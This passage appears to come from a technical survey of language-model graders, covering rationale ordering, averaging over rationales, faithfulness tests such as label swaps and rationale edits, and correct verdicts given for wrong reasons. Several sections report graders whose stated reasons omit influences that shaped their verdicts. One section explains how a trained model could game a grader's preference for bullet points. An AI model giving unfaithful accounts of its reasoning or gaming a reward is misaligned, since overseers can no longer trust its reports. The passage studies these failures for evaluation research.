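| Score only | 0.664 | 0.683 |
| Rationale, then score | 0.682 | 0.706 |
| Score, then rationale | 0.711 | 0.729 |

The score-first model did best even though it chose each score before writing its rationale, so its advantage over the score-only model must come from training. Learning to write rationales seems to have changed the model's weights in ways that also improved its scoring.

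Do and colleagues argue that deciding the score first anchors the rationale, while a rationale written without a score makes the later score less stable. The training data suggest another explanation. The large model had seen the human score when it wrote each rationale, so its wording probably hinted strongly at that score. The rationale-first model could learn to rely on those hints during training, but at test time it had to write its own rationales without knowing any score, and these were probably less informative.

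An earlier experiment showed that this kind of training mismatch can lower a grader's accuracy. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built graders that write a critique, then use a small added component to score the answer based on the question, answer and critique. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, these graders beat ordinary reward models by 4.65 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 with a 70-billion-parameter one. When the researchers trained the scoring component on a larger model's critiques instead of the grader's own, accuracy dropped by 5.60 points for the smaller grader, more than its whole gain, and by 3.03 points for the larger one.

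Longer reasoning before the verdict can help much more. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 89.7% and used less than twice the computation. Giving the model seven worked examples instead added only about 4.5 points and used eight times as much computation as the baseline. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, thinking raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%.

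On safety questions, however, a detailed rubric brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 95.3%, against 87.7% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the rubric spelling out the specific policies the model needed to follow. Even with thinking, their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse than guessing, scoring below 50% on both the safety questions and the hardest chat questions. Written reasoning seems to help when the grader can reason competently about the task, and otherwise to do little or even cause harm.

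### Averaging over several rationales

A grader that writes its rationale first can give a misleading confidence figure even when its reasoning is good, because the rationale has usually named a winner by the time the software reads the probability of the verdict. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in a model that reasoned step by step about which of two answers was better, and whose probabilities were used as training targets. The probabilities were typically close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Restricting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results.

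That fix makes each label less extreme, but it doesn't show which cases are close. A better estimate has to account for the other rationales the grader could have written. The sum over rationales from the formula for outcome-only training does this, once each term is split into its two factors:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid \xi) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r \mid \xi)\;\pi_\theta(v \mid \xi, r)$$

This is an average of the verdict's probability over all rationales, weighted by how likely the grader is to write each one. No one can list every rationale, but sampling $K$ of them gives an estimate:

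$$\hat{p}(v) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(v \mid \xi, r_i), \qquad r_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \xi)$$

Both formulas are forms of *rationale-conditioned scoring*.

Suppose that 7 out of 10 rationales favour answer A and 3 favour answer B, and that each leaves the grader 98% confident in its own side. A single grading reports a probability for A of either 0.98 or 0.02. The average is

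$$0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.692$$

The grader therefore leans towards A but is far from certain. You can't tell this from either figure alone. A single figure has a standard deviation of about 0.44. Averaging ten independent samples cuts this to 0.14, and averaging 32 cuts it to 0.08. Restricting each figure to between 0.40 and 0.60 would give 0.60 seven times and 0.40 three times, for an average of 0.54. If all ten rationales favoured A, the restricted average would be only slightly higher, at 0.60, while averaging the unrestricted figures would give 0.98.

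In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used this method to check mathematics, normally with 32 rationales per solution. In one of their examples, a solution rewrote −1 + 3(*x* − 8)/2 as 3*x*/2 − 23/2, when the last term should be 13. In the rationale they print, the grader finds the error and rejects the solution. The average probability of "Yes", however, was 0.438. If the grader was nearly certain after each rationale, it must have accepted the wrong solution in about 14 of the 32 cases. A single grading would have had a substantial chance of passing the solution, but averaging gave the correct verdict.

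Averaging over several rationales reduces random error but not systematic error. If each rationale has a 70% chance of favouring the correct verdict, a majority of 11 will be right about 92% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, the majority will be right about 8% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. An average of 0.69 describes how the grader's own rationales divide, not the probability that A is better. Only a comparison with reference answers can show whether that split is well calibrated.

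The benefit of averaging also varied between tasks in these early systems. In *Generative Verifiers*, averaging as few as two rationales beat a single grading. Ankner and colleagues averaged up to 16 critiques, which helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Within those questions, only answers of one or two sentences benefited consistently. For longer answers, accuracy fell once they averaged more than eight critiques.

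### Using the whole distribution of scores

The average of a grader's possible scores can carry more information than the score it prints. Suppose a grader gives an answer a score of 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The most likely score, or *mode*, is 3. The mean is

$$3 \times 0.40 + 4 \times 0.35 + 5 \times 0.25 = 3.85$$

Suppose a second answer gets a 3 with probability 0.90, and a 2 or a 4 with probability 0.05 each. Its most likely score is also 3, and its mean is 3.00. A parser that reads only the most likely score would record a tie, even though the first answer's mean is clearly higher.

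Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods on GPT-4o and three smaller open models. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, and ties explained most of the difference. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without an explanation, the mode produced ties in 17% of RewardBench comparisons. The mean picked the better answer in roughly 72% of those ties.

After writing an explanation, a grader often puts nearly all the probability on one score, and taking the mean then adds little. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's RewardBench scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When GPT-4o had to choose between two answers, explaining first reduced the standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002, which left almost no uncertainty for the mean to capture, even in close cases.

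When scoring, graders that used the mean were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one answer at a time, got 79.3% of RewardBench pairs right without explaining and 72.7% when it explained first. But when the same model chose between two answers directly, explaining first raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%. Wang, Zhang and Choi believe that comparing answers is hard enough for small models that the reasoning helps more than the loss of spread hurts.

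This helps reconcile their results with those of Jayarao and colleagues, who also had small models choose between two answers. The two studies also used different kinds of reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for a brief explanation before the judgment, while Jayarao and colleagues used Qwen3's thinking mode, which lets the model work through a problem at length. Neither study averaged over many gradings that included reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues combined repeated verdicts only with thinking turned off, and tripling the computation this way raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by less than one point.

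## Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

An unfaithful rationale can fit its verdict perfectly, so reading the output can't reveal that it is unfaithful, as in the earlier example of the weak student. Asking the grader to explain further doesn't help much, because the new explanation may be unfaithful too.

Researchers have tried two ways to test whether a grader's stated reasons produced its verdict. One is to check whether the reasons predict the verdicts across many gradings. The other is to change the input or the rationale and see whether the verdict changes.

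### Predicting verdicts from criterion scores

Some graders score an answer on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. If those scores are the reasons for the verdict, they should predict it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) use the term *schematic adherence* for how well the scores predict the verdict. They measured it on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. The grader compared a model's answer with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. Each comparison used a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

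Write $f_{ij}$ for the score on criterion $j$ in grading $i$, and $o_i$ for the overall verdict. The simplest model is a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

A regression finds the weights $\beta_j$ that best predict the grader's verdicts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. If $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average one, the criteria explain this share of the variance:

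$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Feuer and colleagues also fitted a model with squares and products of the criterion scores, and used whichever $R^2$ was higher.

| Grader | $R^2$, weighted sum | $R^2$, with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
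| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures may overstate the problem, because a grader can combine its criteria sensibly without following a weighted sum. A serious factual error might outweigh everything else. The squares and products can capture some of this, but they add only two to four percentage points. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, uses a stricter check that calculates the most that any function of a criterion score could explain.

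Neither check allows for weights that change from one question to the next, although the prompt told graders to think about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". Suppose a grader considers only correctness on half the questions and only style on the other half, and that the two scores are uncorrelated and equally variable. Every verdict then follows exactly from one of the scores, but the best possible formula, the average of the two, explains only half the variance in the verdicts because the scores don't show which criterion the grader used.

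However, if the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the explained share in the example rises to $(1+\rho)/2$. Feuer and colleagues report correlations above 0.93 between most of their criteria, which would leave at most 3.5% unexplained. Changing weights would then matter very little, provided the correlations hold for individual gradings and not just for averages over many questions. Fitting separate weights to groups of similar questions would be a better test. Feuer and colleagues define a version that does this, but their headline figures use one set of weights throughout.

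Formatting failures also complicate the comparison. The software couldn't extract DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in 8% to 40% of cases, depending on the setting, and recorded these as ties. For GPT-4o-mini the rate was 0.06%. Some of the gap between the two may therefore come from these failures rather than from how the models reach verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) nevertheless converts the unexplained share into a measure of bias, $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, and adjusts the grader's scores to limit its effect. Treating the whole unexplained share as bias seems too strong, since it also includes legitimate reweighting and noise.

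High adherence can also mislead, because a grader might form one overall impression and score every criterion to match it. The scores would then predict the verdict without having produced it. Psychologists call this a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for it in twelve graders of student essays by measuring the correlation that remained between criterion scores after adjusting statistically for real differences between essays. The average correlation was 0.26, about the same as for the human raters with the strongest halo effect in the comparison.

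### Changing the source labels

An experiment can test for influence more directly. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases written by the same language model. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels in five ways:

- **Hidden.** The grader sees no labels.
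- **True.** Summary 1 carries the label of a language model and summary 2 that of older software that extracts sentences from the document. For the paraphrase pairs, these labels are "true" only by convention.
- **Swapped.** The two labels change places.
- **Placebo.** The summaries carry a credible-looking badge that says nothing about quality.
- **Corrected afterwards.** The grader decides with swapped labels, then sees the true ones and can revise its verdict.

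The shift in verdicts is how much more or less often the grader picks a given summary than in the hidden condition. The table shows how often each model picked summary 1 when the prompt asked directly for a verdict and a short explanation. The last column shows how often each model changed its verdict after the correction.

| Grader | Hidden | True | Swapped | Placebo | Changed after correction |
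|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |

With true labels, every grader moved sharply towards summary 1, which was labelled as a language model's. With the labels swapped, the graders still picked summary 1 far more often than with hidden labels, although following the label would have moved them towards summary 2. Averaged over the true and swapped conditions, showing labels raised the share of picks for summary 1 by 29 to 49 points. The effect of which summary had which label, calculated as half the difference between the two conditions, was 10 points for Gemma, 5 for Llama and none for the others. However, Mistral and Zephyr picked summary 1 100% of the time in both conditions,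 which could hide an effect.

So irrelevant text in the prompt changed the verdicts a great deal, but there is little sign that the graders favoured a particular source. This reading is uncertain because another breakdown in the same paper shows verdicts moving 21 to 25 points towards summary 2 when the labels were swapped, and the paper does not reconcile the two results.

The revisions after a correction are also hard to attribute to the labels. Mistral picked summary 1 every time with either set of labels, so it had no obvious reason to change its verdict when the labels changed, yet it did so in 76% of cases. Perhaps it treated the correction itself as a sign that its first verdict was wrong.

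To study explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases where the verdict was the same with hidden and swapped labels. They converted each explanation $e$ into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two versions:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{swapped}},\, e_{\text{hidden}})}{2}$$

This measure is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Each of the five graders averaged between 0.75 and 0.81, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as substantial rewriting. By their formula, those averages correspond to cosines of about −0.5 to −0.6, which would be very strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts, so the published numbers probably come from a different calculation.

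They also checked whether each explanation's embedding was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other label. It was closer to the favoured label in about 43% of cases for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other graders. These rates are all below half, so they are weak evidence that the graders adapted their explanations to the labels.

### Locking the evidence before scoring

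Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, splits grading into stages. The grader first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a score or verdict. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it can no longer change, and the totals decide the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues compared this method with a simpler prompt that names the same four criteria but has no locked notes and still puts the verdict before the explanation.

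| Grader | Direct prompt | Criteria named | Notes locked | Ties with notes locked, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +46 | +58 | +0.5 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +39 | +55 | +0.5 | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | +45 | +71 | −0.3 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +29 | +70 | +1.0 | 89% |
| Zephyr-7B | +49 | +66 | +0.1 | 90% |

The first three columns of numbers show the shift towards summary 1, in percentage points, when true labels replaced hidden ones. Naming the criteria made the graders more sensitive to labels, while locking the notes nearly eliminated the shift. With the notes locked, fewer verdicts also changed after a correction (5% to 22%).

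Most of this stability comes from ties. Judging by the human check, a tie is usually the right verdict for these pairs, and the direct prompt never produced one. But a grader that called everything a tie would also look perfectly stable. The experiment doesn't show whether the locked version can still pick the better summary when there is one. It also can't separate the effect of locking from the effect of adding up coarse scores, which makes equal totals likely. The labels were visible while the grader wrote its notes, so locking could also preserve a biased note.

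### Why stability is a poor stand-in for faithfulness

Tapwal and colleagues call stability under irrelevant cues "necessary (but not sufficient)" for reliable explanations. It is clearly not sufficient. A grader's verdicts can be unaffected by source labels and still depend on length or order, or on good reasons other than the ones it gives. They can also be stable because the grader barely responds to anything.

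*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is separate from Zheng and colleagues' study of the same name, has an example of this. One model wrote pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a rubric item and one meant to violate it, and another model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded them. Across 493 pairs, the verdict changed in the right direction 38% of the time and in the wrong direction 18%. In the remaining 44% it did not change, although it should have. A fair test of stability therefore needs edits that should change the verdict as well as edits that should not. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses both, combining edits such as turning "some" into "all" with changes in length and formatting.

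Stability isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness either. A grader that writes "I prefer this answer because an expert wrote it" may be biased, but its rationale is faithful because it discloses the influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six graders factual answers and short stories with invented labels for the author or date. To measure the labels' influence and whether the graders disclosed it, they compared how often a grader picked the first text under each arrangement of the labels, and counted how often its reason mentioned the labels.

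On stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 percentage points towards texts labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950, but its reasons never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B's choices shifted by 74 points towards "educated" authors, and it mentioned education in 13% of its reasons. On factual questions, the same model mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although swapping that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. Mentioning a label is evidently separate from being influenced by it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) makes the same distinction for citations, which a grader may notice without any effect on its preference.

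Small shifts need more caution because Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs per condition, so chance could produce a difference of several points. Verdicts can also vary between identical runs, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard with nothing changed, and the outcome differed on 21.2% of prompts.

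A rationale that doesn't mention a label isn't necessarily false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint that affected it. For example, a label might make a grader look harder for mistakes in one answer, and the grader could then base its verdict on the mistakes it finds. The rationale would then be incomplete rather than invented. Still, an explanation that omits a 71-point influence doesn't much help someone decide whether to trust the verdict.

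### Editing the rationale itself

All of these experiments change the input. To find out whether a verdict depends on the rationale, researchers can keep the input fixed and edit the rationale. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking the Chain* with twelve open models, turning off built-in reasoning in those that had it. In one task, the model graded a chemistry answer by marking each item of a weighted rubric true or false and then giving a total score. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the score again. Since the marks determine the total, each edit had only one correct result. They did the same with a fact-checking task in which answers to smaller questions determine the verdict.

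Averaged over the twelve models, the chemistry score matched the model's own rubric 63% of the time before the edit and the edited rubric 58% of the time afterwards. For fact-checking, the figures were 70% and 55%. Somov and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, the share of cases that match both times, which was 46% for both tasks. That share cannot exceed the match rate before the edit, so it exaggerates how much the edits disrupted the chemistry grading. Qwen3-32B, for instance, followed its own rubric 85% of the time and the edited one 86%.

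Many of the chemistry failures therefore seem to come from adding up the points incorrectly. When the models passed their rubric to a program that calculated the score, the gap between the first measure and the stricter one fell to 2 points or less for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gap also nearly disappeared in fact-checking, where Somov and colleagues suspect a different cause. Models could often judge a claim without the smaller questions, and seemed reluctant to abandon a verdict they had already reached. Models also generally followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that fixed one. A teacher who corrects a grader's rubric can't assume that the score will change to match unless a program computes it.

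Prose is harder to edit cleanly because it usually states its own conclusion. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning tends to take the answer stated in it instead of working through the steps again. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports something similar in a grader that reasons first, whose verdict field merely copies a decision already made in the prose. Changing "Response A is better" to "Response B is better" would probably flip such a grader's verdict, but would reveal little about whether the earlier reasons had any effect. *CRoS* (2026) points out that if the rationale is cut short instead, the answer may change only because the model has lost information it needed.

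*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order. When the researchers set the verdict on a factual claim to the wrong answer and had the model write the justification around it, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the right one in 44% of cases. They also altered the justifications, without letting the text give the verdict away, and found that the model's verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification. In normal use, however, the model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before it had written most of the justification. An early verdict can therefore shape the justification and still depend on it afterwards.

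## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Accuracy doesn't show whether a grader rejected an answer for its flaw or for its layout. A grader with poor reasons will still often choose correctly, because there are only two answers to choose from. If the better answer is also the tidier one in 75% of pairs, a grader that judges only by tidiness will be 75% accurate. Many graders score about the same on HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs with human preferences and written comments.

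In the earlier advertising example, o3 and o3-mini made the same correct choice for very different reasons. The user wanted ads for a product called "Tips", with the message "play your game in advance". Human annotators preferred the second set of ads, though they complained that it leaves out the idea of playing in advance. They complained that the first set never names the product, uses hashtags and breaks the 100-character limit. o3 reported that at least two ads in the first set ran to 110–120 characters, and it also flagged the missing name and the missing message.

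o3-mini, which matched none of these complaints, did mention the limit, but only to praise the second set for its heading, "Under 100 Characters". Nothing in its listed reasons suggests that it counted, so a set of overlong ads under the same heading might well have earned the same praise.

### Counting the human reasons a grader finds

Wang and colleagues built a test from 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. GPT-5 condensed the annotators' comments on each pair into a list of specific complaints, leaving out vague remarks and conflicting statements. Each list has three to seven complaints, averaging 4.4. The grader being tested writes its five most important reasons and then its verdict. Another model scores how well the grader's reasons match each complaint, from 0 (missing, contradicted or too general) to 1 (fully expressed). Each reason can count towards only one complaint, so the grader can't get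 credit several times for a single sweeping criticism.

If pair $k$ has $n_k$ human reasons, and $s_{ki}$ is the score of reason $i$ under the best one-to-one matching, the measure over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} s_{ki}$$

In one comparison of two pieces of fan fiction, the annotators complained that the losing story gave two characters the same name, dwelt on a romance and barely described its setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right story, but its only remark that earned credit was that the losing story "has a Hinata dragon", which mentions the duplicated name. It also called the winning story "more descriptive", which is close to the third complaint but too general to count. Its reasoning scored 0.25, 0 and 0 on the three complaints, for an average of 0.083.

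The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 0.4 of the human reasons. GPT-5 recovered 0.36 and GPT-4o 0.25, while o3-mini recovered 0.21, almost 50% less than o3. The models differed much less in accuracy, which ranged from roughly 76% to 82%.

A score of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing how a person would score. The lists combine comments from several annotators, so one careful expert would probably miss some of the items too. The measure is more useful for ranking graders. Using a different model to match the reasons gave nearly identical scores, and the ranking changed little on creative-writing pairs with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

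Two of the paper's terms are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues call their measure "rationale consistency", but it measures how well a grader's reasons match human reasons, not whether those reasons support the verdict. A grader could list all four complaints about the ads, choose the wrong set and still get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues also describe right verdicts with wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model behaves well during training so it can pursue other goals later. The tests don't measure intent, and o3-mini's praise for a heading isn't evidence of it.

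### The share of correct verdicts that miss the main reason

Lai and colleagues ask a simpler question about each grading. They give every pair a reference rationale, and a checking model identifies the decisive reason in it, such as a factual error. The model then decides whether the grader's rationale explicitly names that reason. Write $m = 1$ if it does and $m = 0$ if it doesn't. Their measure of spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check:

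$$\text{S-Corr} = P(m = 0 \mid v = v^\star)$$

Lai and colleagues also report a *fidelity score*, the share of all gradings in which both the verdict and the reason are right. It equals accuracy multiplied by $(1 - \text{S-Corr})$. The table gives some of their results on HelpSteer3 and on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark discussed earlier.

| Grader | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 |
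|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 66.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | 36.7% |

GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, differ by half a point in accuracy on HelpSteer3, but GPT-OSS-120B missed the main reason more than three times as often. RRM-32B, an open model built for grading, missed it in most of its correct verdicts.

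Lai and colleagues conclude that thinking before the verdict reduces spurious correctness, and it did for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate of spurious correctness rose on all three benchmarks, including from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3.

"Spurious" is too strong a word for some of the cases this check catches. A rationale fails the check if it is vague, or if it gives a different but sensible reason. The grader may also have detected the decisive flaw but left it out of its explanation.

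The same grader can look weak on one measure and strong on the other. GPT-5 recovers little more than a third of the human reasons in Wang and colleagues' test, but with thinking on, it misses the main reason in only 11.7% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. Both can be true because a grader can find the most important flaw and overlook most of the smaller ones.

### Two equally accurate graders in training

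Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B to test whether these differences matter when a grader supplies the reward for training another model. The two models' accuracy was within one percentage point on all three benchmarks, including PPE-Preference, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, but their spurious correctness differed by 17 to 26 points.

Each grader supervised the training of a copy of Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the grader compared the copy's answer with a fixed answer from another model and gave a reward of +1 if it preferred the copy's answer and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the fixed one got −1. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B as the grader also kept improving on separate tests of chat, science, mathematics, code and instruction following, but the average score of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those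 tests.

One such pair is enough to show that similar benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee similar results in training. But bad reasons may not have caused the collapse, since RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and in how their developers trained them, and reinforcement learning runs can diverge by chance.

The model also received only +1 or −1 during training, not the rationale, so poor reasoning could do harm only through poor verdicts. Suppose a grader favors answers with bullet points. It will usually be right on a benchmark where good answers tend to have them. But during training, the model can learn to add bullet points to everything, and they then no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. This would explain how two graders that were equally accurate before training could have such different effects, but confirming it would require checking RRM-32B's verdicts throughout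 the run.

Lai and colleagues offer broader evidence from seven graders, four of which they trained themselves. They compared each grader's benchmark results with the average test score of the model trained with that grader. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score, depending on the benchmark, but only 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

RRM-32B accounts for much of that contrast. Across the other six graders, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still predicts training results better than accuracy does on every benchmark. This evidence is promising but thin, because all six graders are versions of just two Qwen3 models.

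### Who decides which reasons are right

Both measures treat the reference reasons as correct, but some of those reasons are questionable. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, the user wrote that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer said that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and that this would have been a metaphor, not a claim of hypnosis. An annotator complained that the answer didn't point out the wrong name, although it begins "Geoffrey Howe, not Geoffrey Hurd". GPT-5 left that complaint out of the final list but included another, that the answer doesn't directly refute the hypnosis claim. This second complaint is debatable at best, and a grader that read the answer more charitably would lose credit.

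The ads show how a grader can give a sound rationale that omits the reference reason, even when that reason is also sound. Three of the four ads in the first set exceed the 100-character limit only if hashtags count. A grader that didn't count them would have no reason to mention the limit, and could still reject the set for not naming the product.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it matters little in practice, because strong models rarely miss the reference reason. With thinking on, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from different companies, each named the reference reason in about 88% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. This is some evidence that most pairs have one obvious deciding factor, but it doesn't show that the other graders were wrong every time they gave a different reason.

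Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest spurious correctness in the table on all three benchmarks, but this result needs particular caution because the model also wrote the reference rationales and judged whether each grader's rationale matched them. For HelpSteer3, it based the references on three human reviews, which limits the circularity. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it was given only the answers and the correct verdict, and had to generate the reasons itself. When it later graded those pairs, it had to produce reasons it had already generated once.

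The results are consistent with some advantage. From HelpSteer3 to PPE-Preference, spurious correctness fell from 11.7% to 6.9% for GPT-5 and from 12.5% to 8.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with thinking on. It fell proportionally much more for Gemini 3 Pro, from 5.6% to 1.6%. But the pattern isn't clear, because on RewardBench 2 Gemini's rate was about half of GPT-5's, as it was on HelpSteer3.

Lai and colleagues had people repeat the matching for 53 HelpSteer3 cases, and Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.904, where 1 is perfect). All 53 rationales came from Qwen3-14B, so this check is weak evidence of how Gemini judges its own rationales. It also didn't test the references. Gemini's lead would be more convincing if a different model filled each of the three roles, or if people wrote the references.

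### Errors that researchers already know about

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by testing graders on answers with a known error, because they then know the right reason in advance. Jin and Chen did this with the buggy programs in their code-review study. Each program has one label for the type of bug, from six categories such as "missing logic" and "value misuse", and another for its symptom, such as incorrect output or a program that never stops. They used GPT-4o to compare these labels with the graders' rationales, but only when the grader had correctly rejected the program.

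The graders nearly always got the symptom right, with rates between 91% and 100%. They identified the type of bug much less often:

| Grader | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.0% | 75.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.0% | 67.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 52.2% | 41.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 50.0% | 65.7% | 58.3% |

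GPT-4o's 98.2% symptom rate on HumanEval is weak evidence that it found the bugs. Calling a program wrong mostly amounts to saying that it gives the wrong output, so a grader could often name the symptom without finding the bug. Under this prompt, GPT-4o also rejected every buggy HumanEval program and 73% of the correct ones. A grader that rejects so many programs will reject most buggy ones whether or not it understands them. GPT-4o's explanation gave the right type of bug for about 97 of the 164 buggy programs.

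The bug-type figures probably make the graders look worse than they are. Jin and Chen give an example in which a program counts a number's digits by removing them one at a time, but stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The rationale quotes the faulty condition and explains that the loop should continue until the number is 0. A programmer could fix the bug from that description. The rationale still counts as a misdiagnosis because it calls the problem "missing logic" and the label is "value misuse". The categories overlap enough that some mismatches must be disagreements about what to call the bug.

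Graders identified missing logic 81% of the time but operator misuse, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, only 47%. One possible explanation is that "something is missing" is a common criticism of programs, so it is often right when something really is missing. When graders failed to identify the type of bug, they usually named the wrong type rather than none, which could send a programmer looking in the wrong place.

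Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, paired correct written answers on medicine, law, science and other subjects with flawed ones written by GPT-4o. The planted error was an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overconfident claim or a missing qualification. Seven graders chose between the answers in each pair and explained their choice, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the explanation named the planted error.

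In a sample of 700 correct verdicts, 100 from each grader, Claude judged that 622 explanations named the error and 78 did not. A person reviewed all 78 failures and 42 of the successes, and overturned 10 failures and no successes. If the unchecked successes were sound, 68 explanations, or just under 10%, missed the error. The reviewer could see Claude's decisions, which may have discouraged disagreement. Most of the overturned cases involved missing qualifications, where it is harder to tell whether an explanation has identified the problem.

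This 10% is far below the rates that Lai and colleagues found for the weaker graders, but the task was easier. Most of the graders were more than 90% accurate on most types of error, and each pair had one deliberate flaw. Other errors may also be harder to spot. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers for 200 of the questions, all seven graders became less accurate, by up to 40 percentage points on invented facts. Li and colleagues did not report how often the graders named those errors in their explanations.

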